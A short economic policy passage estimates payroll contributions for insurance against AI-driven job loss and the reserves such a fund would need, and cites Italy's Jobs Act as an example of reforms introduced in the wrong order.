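Suppose the average payout is 0.7 years' pay, about half of what American men lost after a mass layoff in good times. If 2 percent of workers lose their jobs each year, the contribution is 1.4 percent of pay. If AI raises job losses to 6 percent, the contribution rises to 4.2 percent. Charging this to employers would make workers more expensive just as firms were deciding whether to replace them.

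If employers had paid an extra 1 percent of pay for the previous ten years, the fund could cover the additional payouts for about three and a half years before contributions had to rise. A government that can borrow cheaply could manage with a smaller reserve, or could tax something other than wages. It would still need time to pass the law, register workers and learn how to pay them. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* gives the same reason why governments should update social insurance before mass layoffs begin.

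Italy introduced its reforms in the wrong order. The Jobs Act weakened dismissal protection for new hires from March 2015, but the unemployment benefit reform in the same package did not take full effect until 2017.
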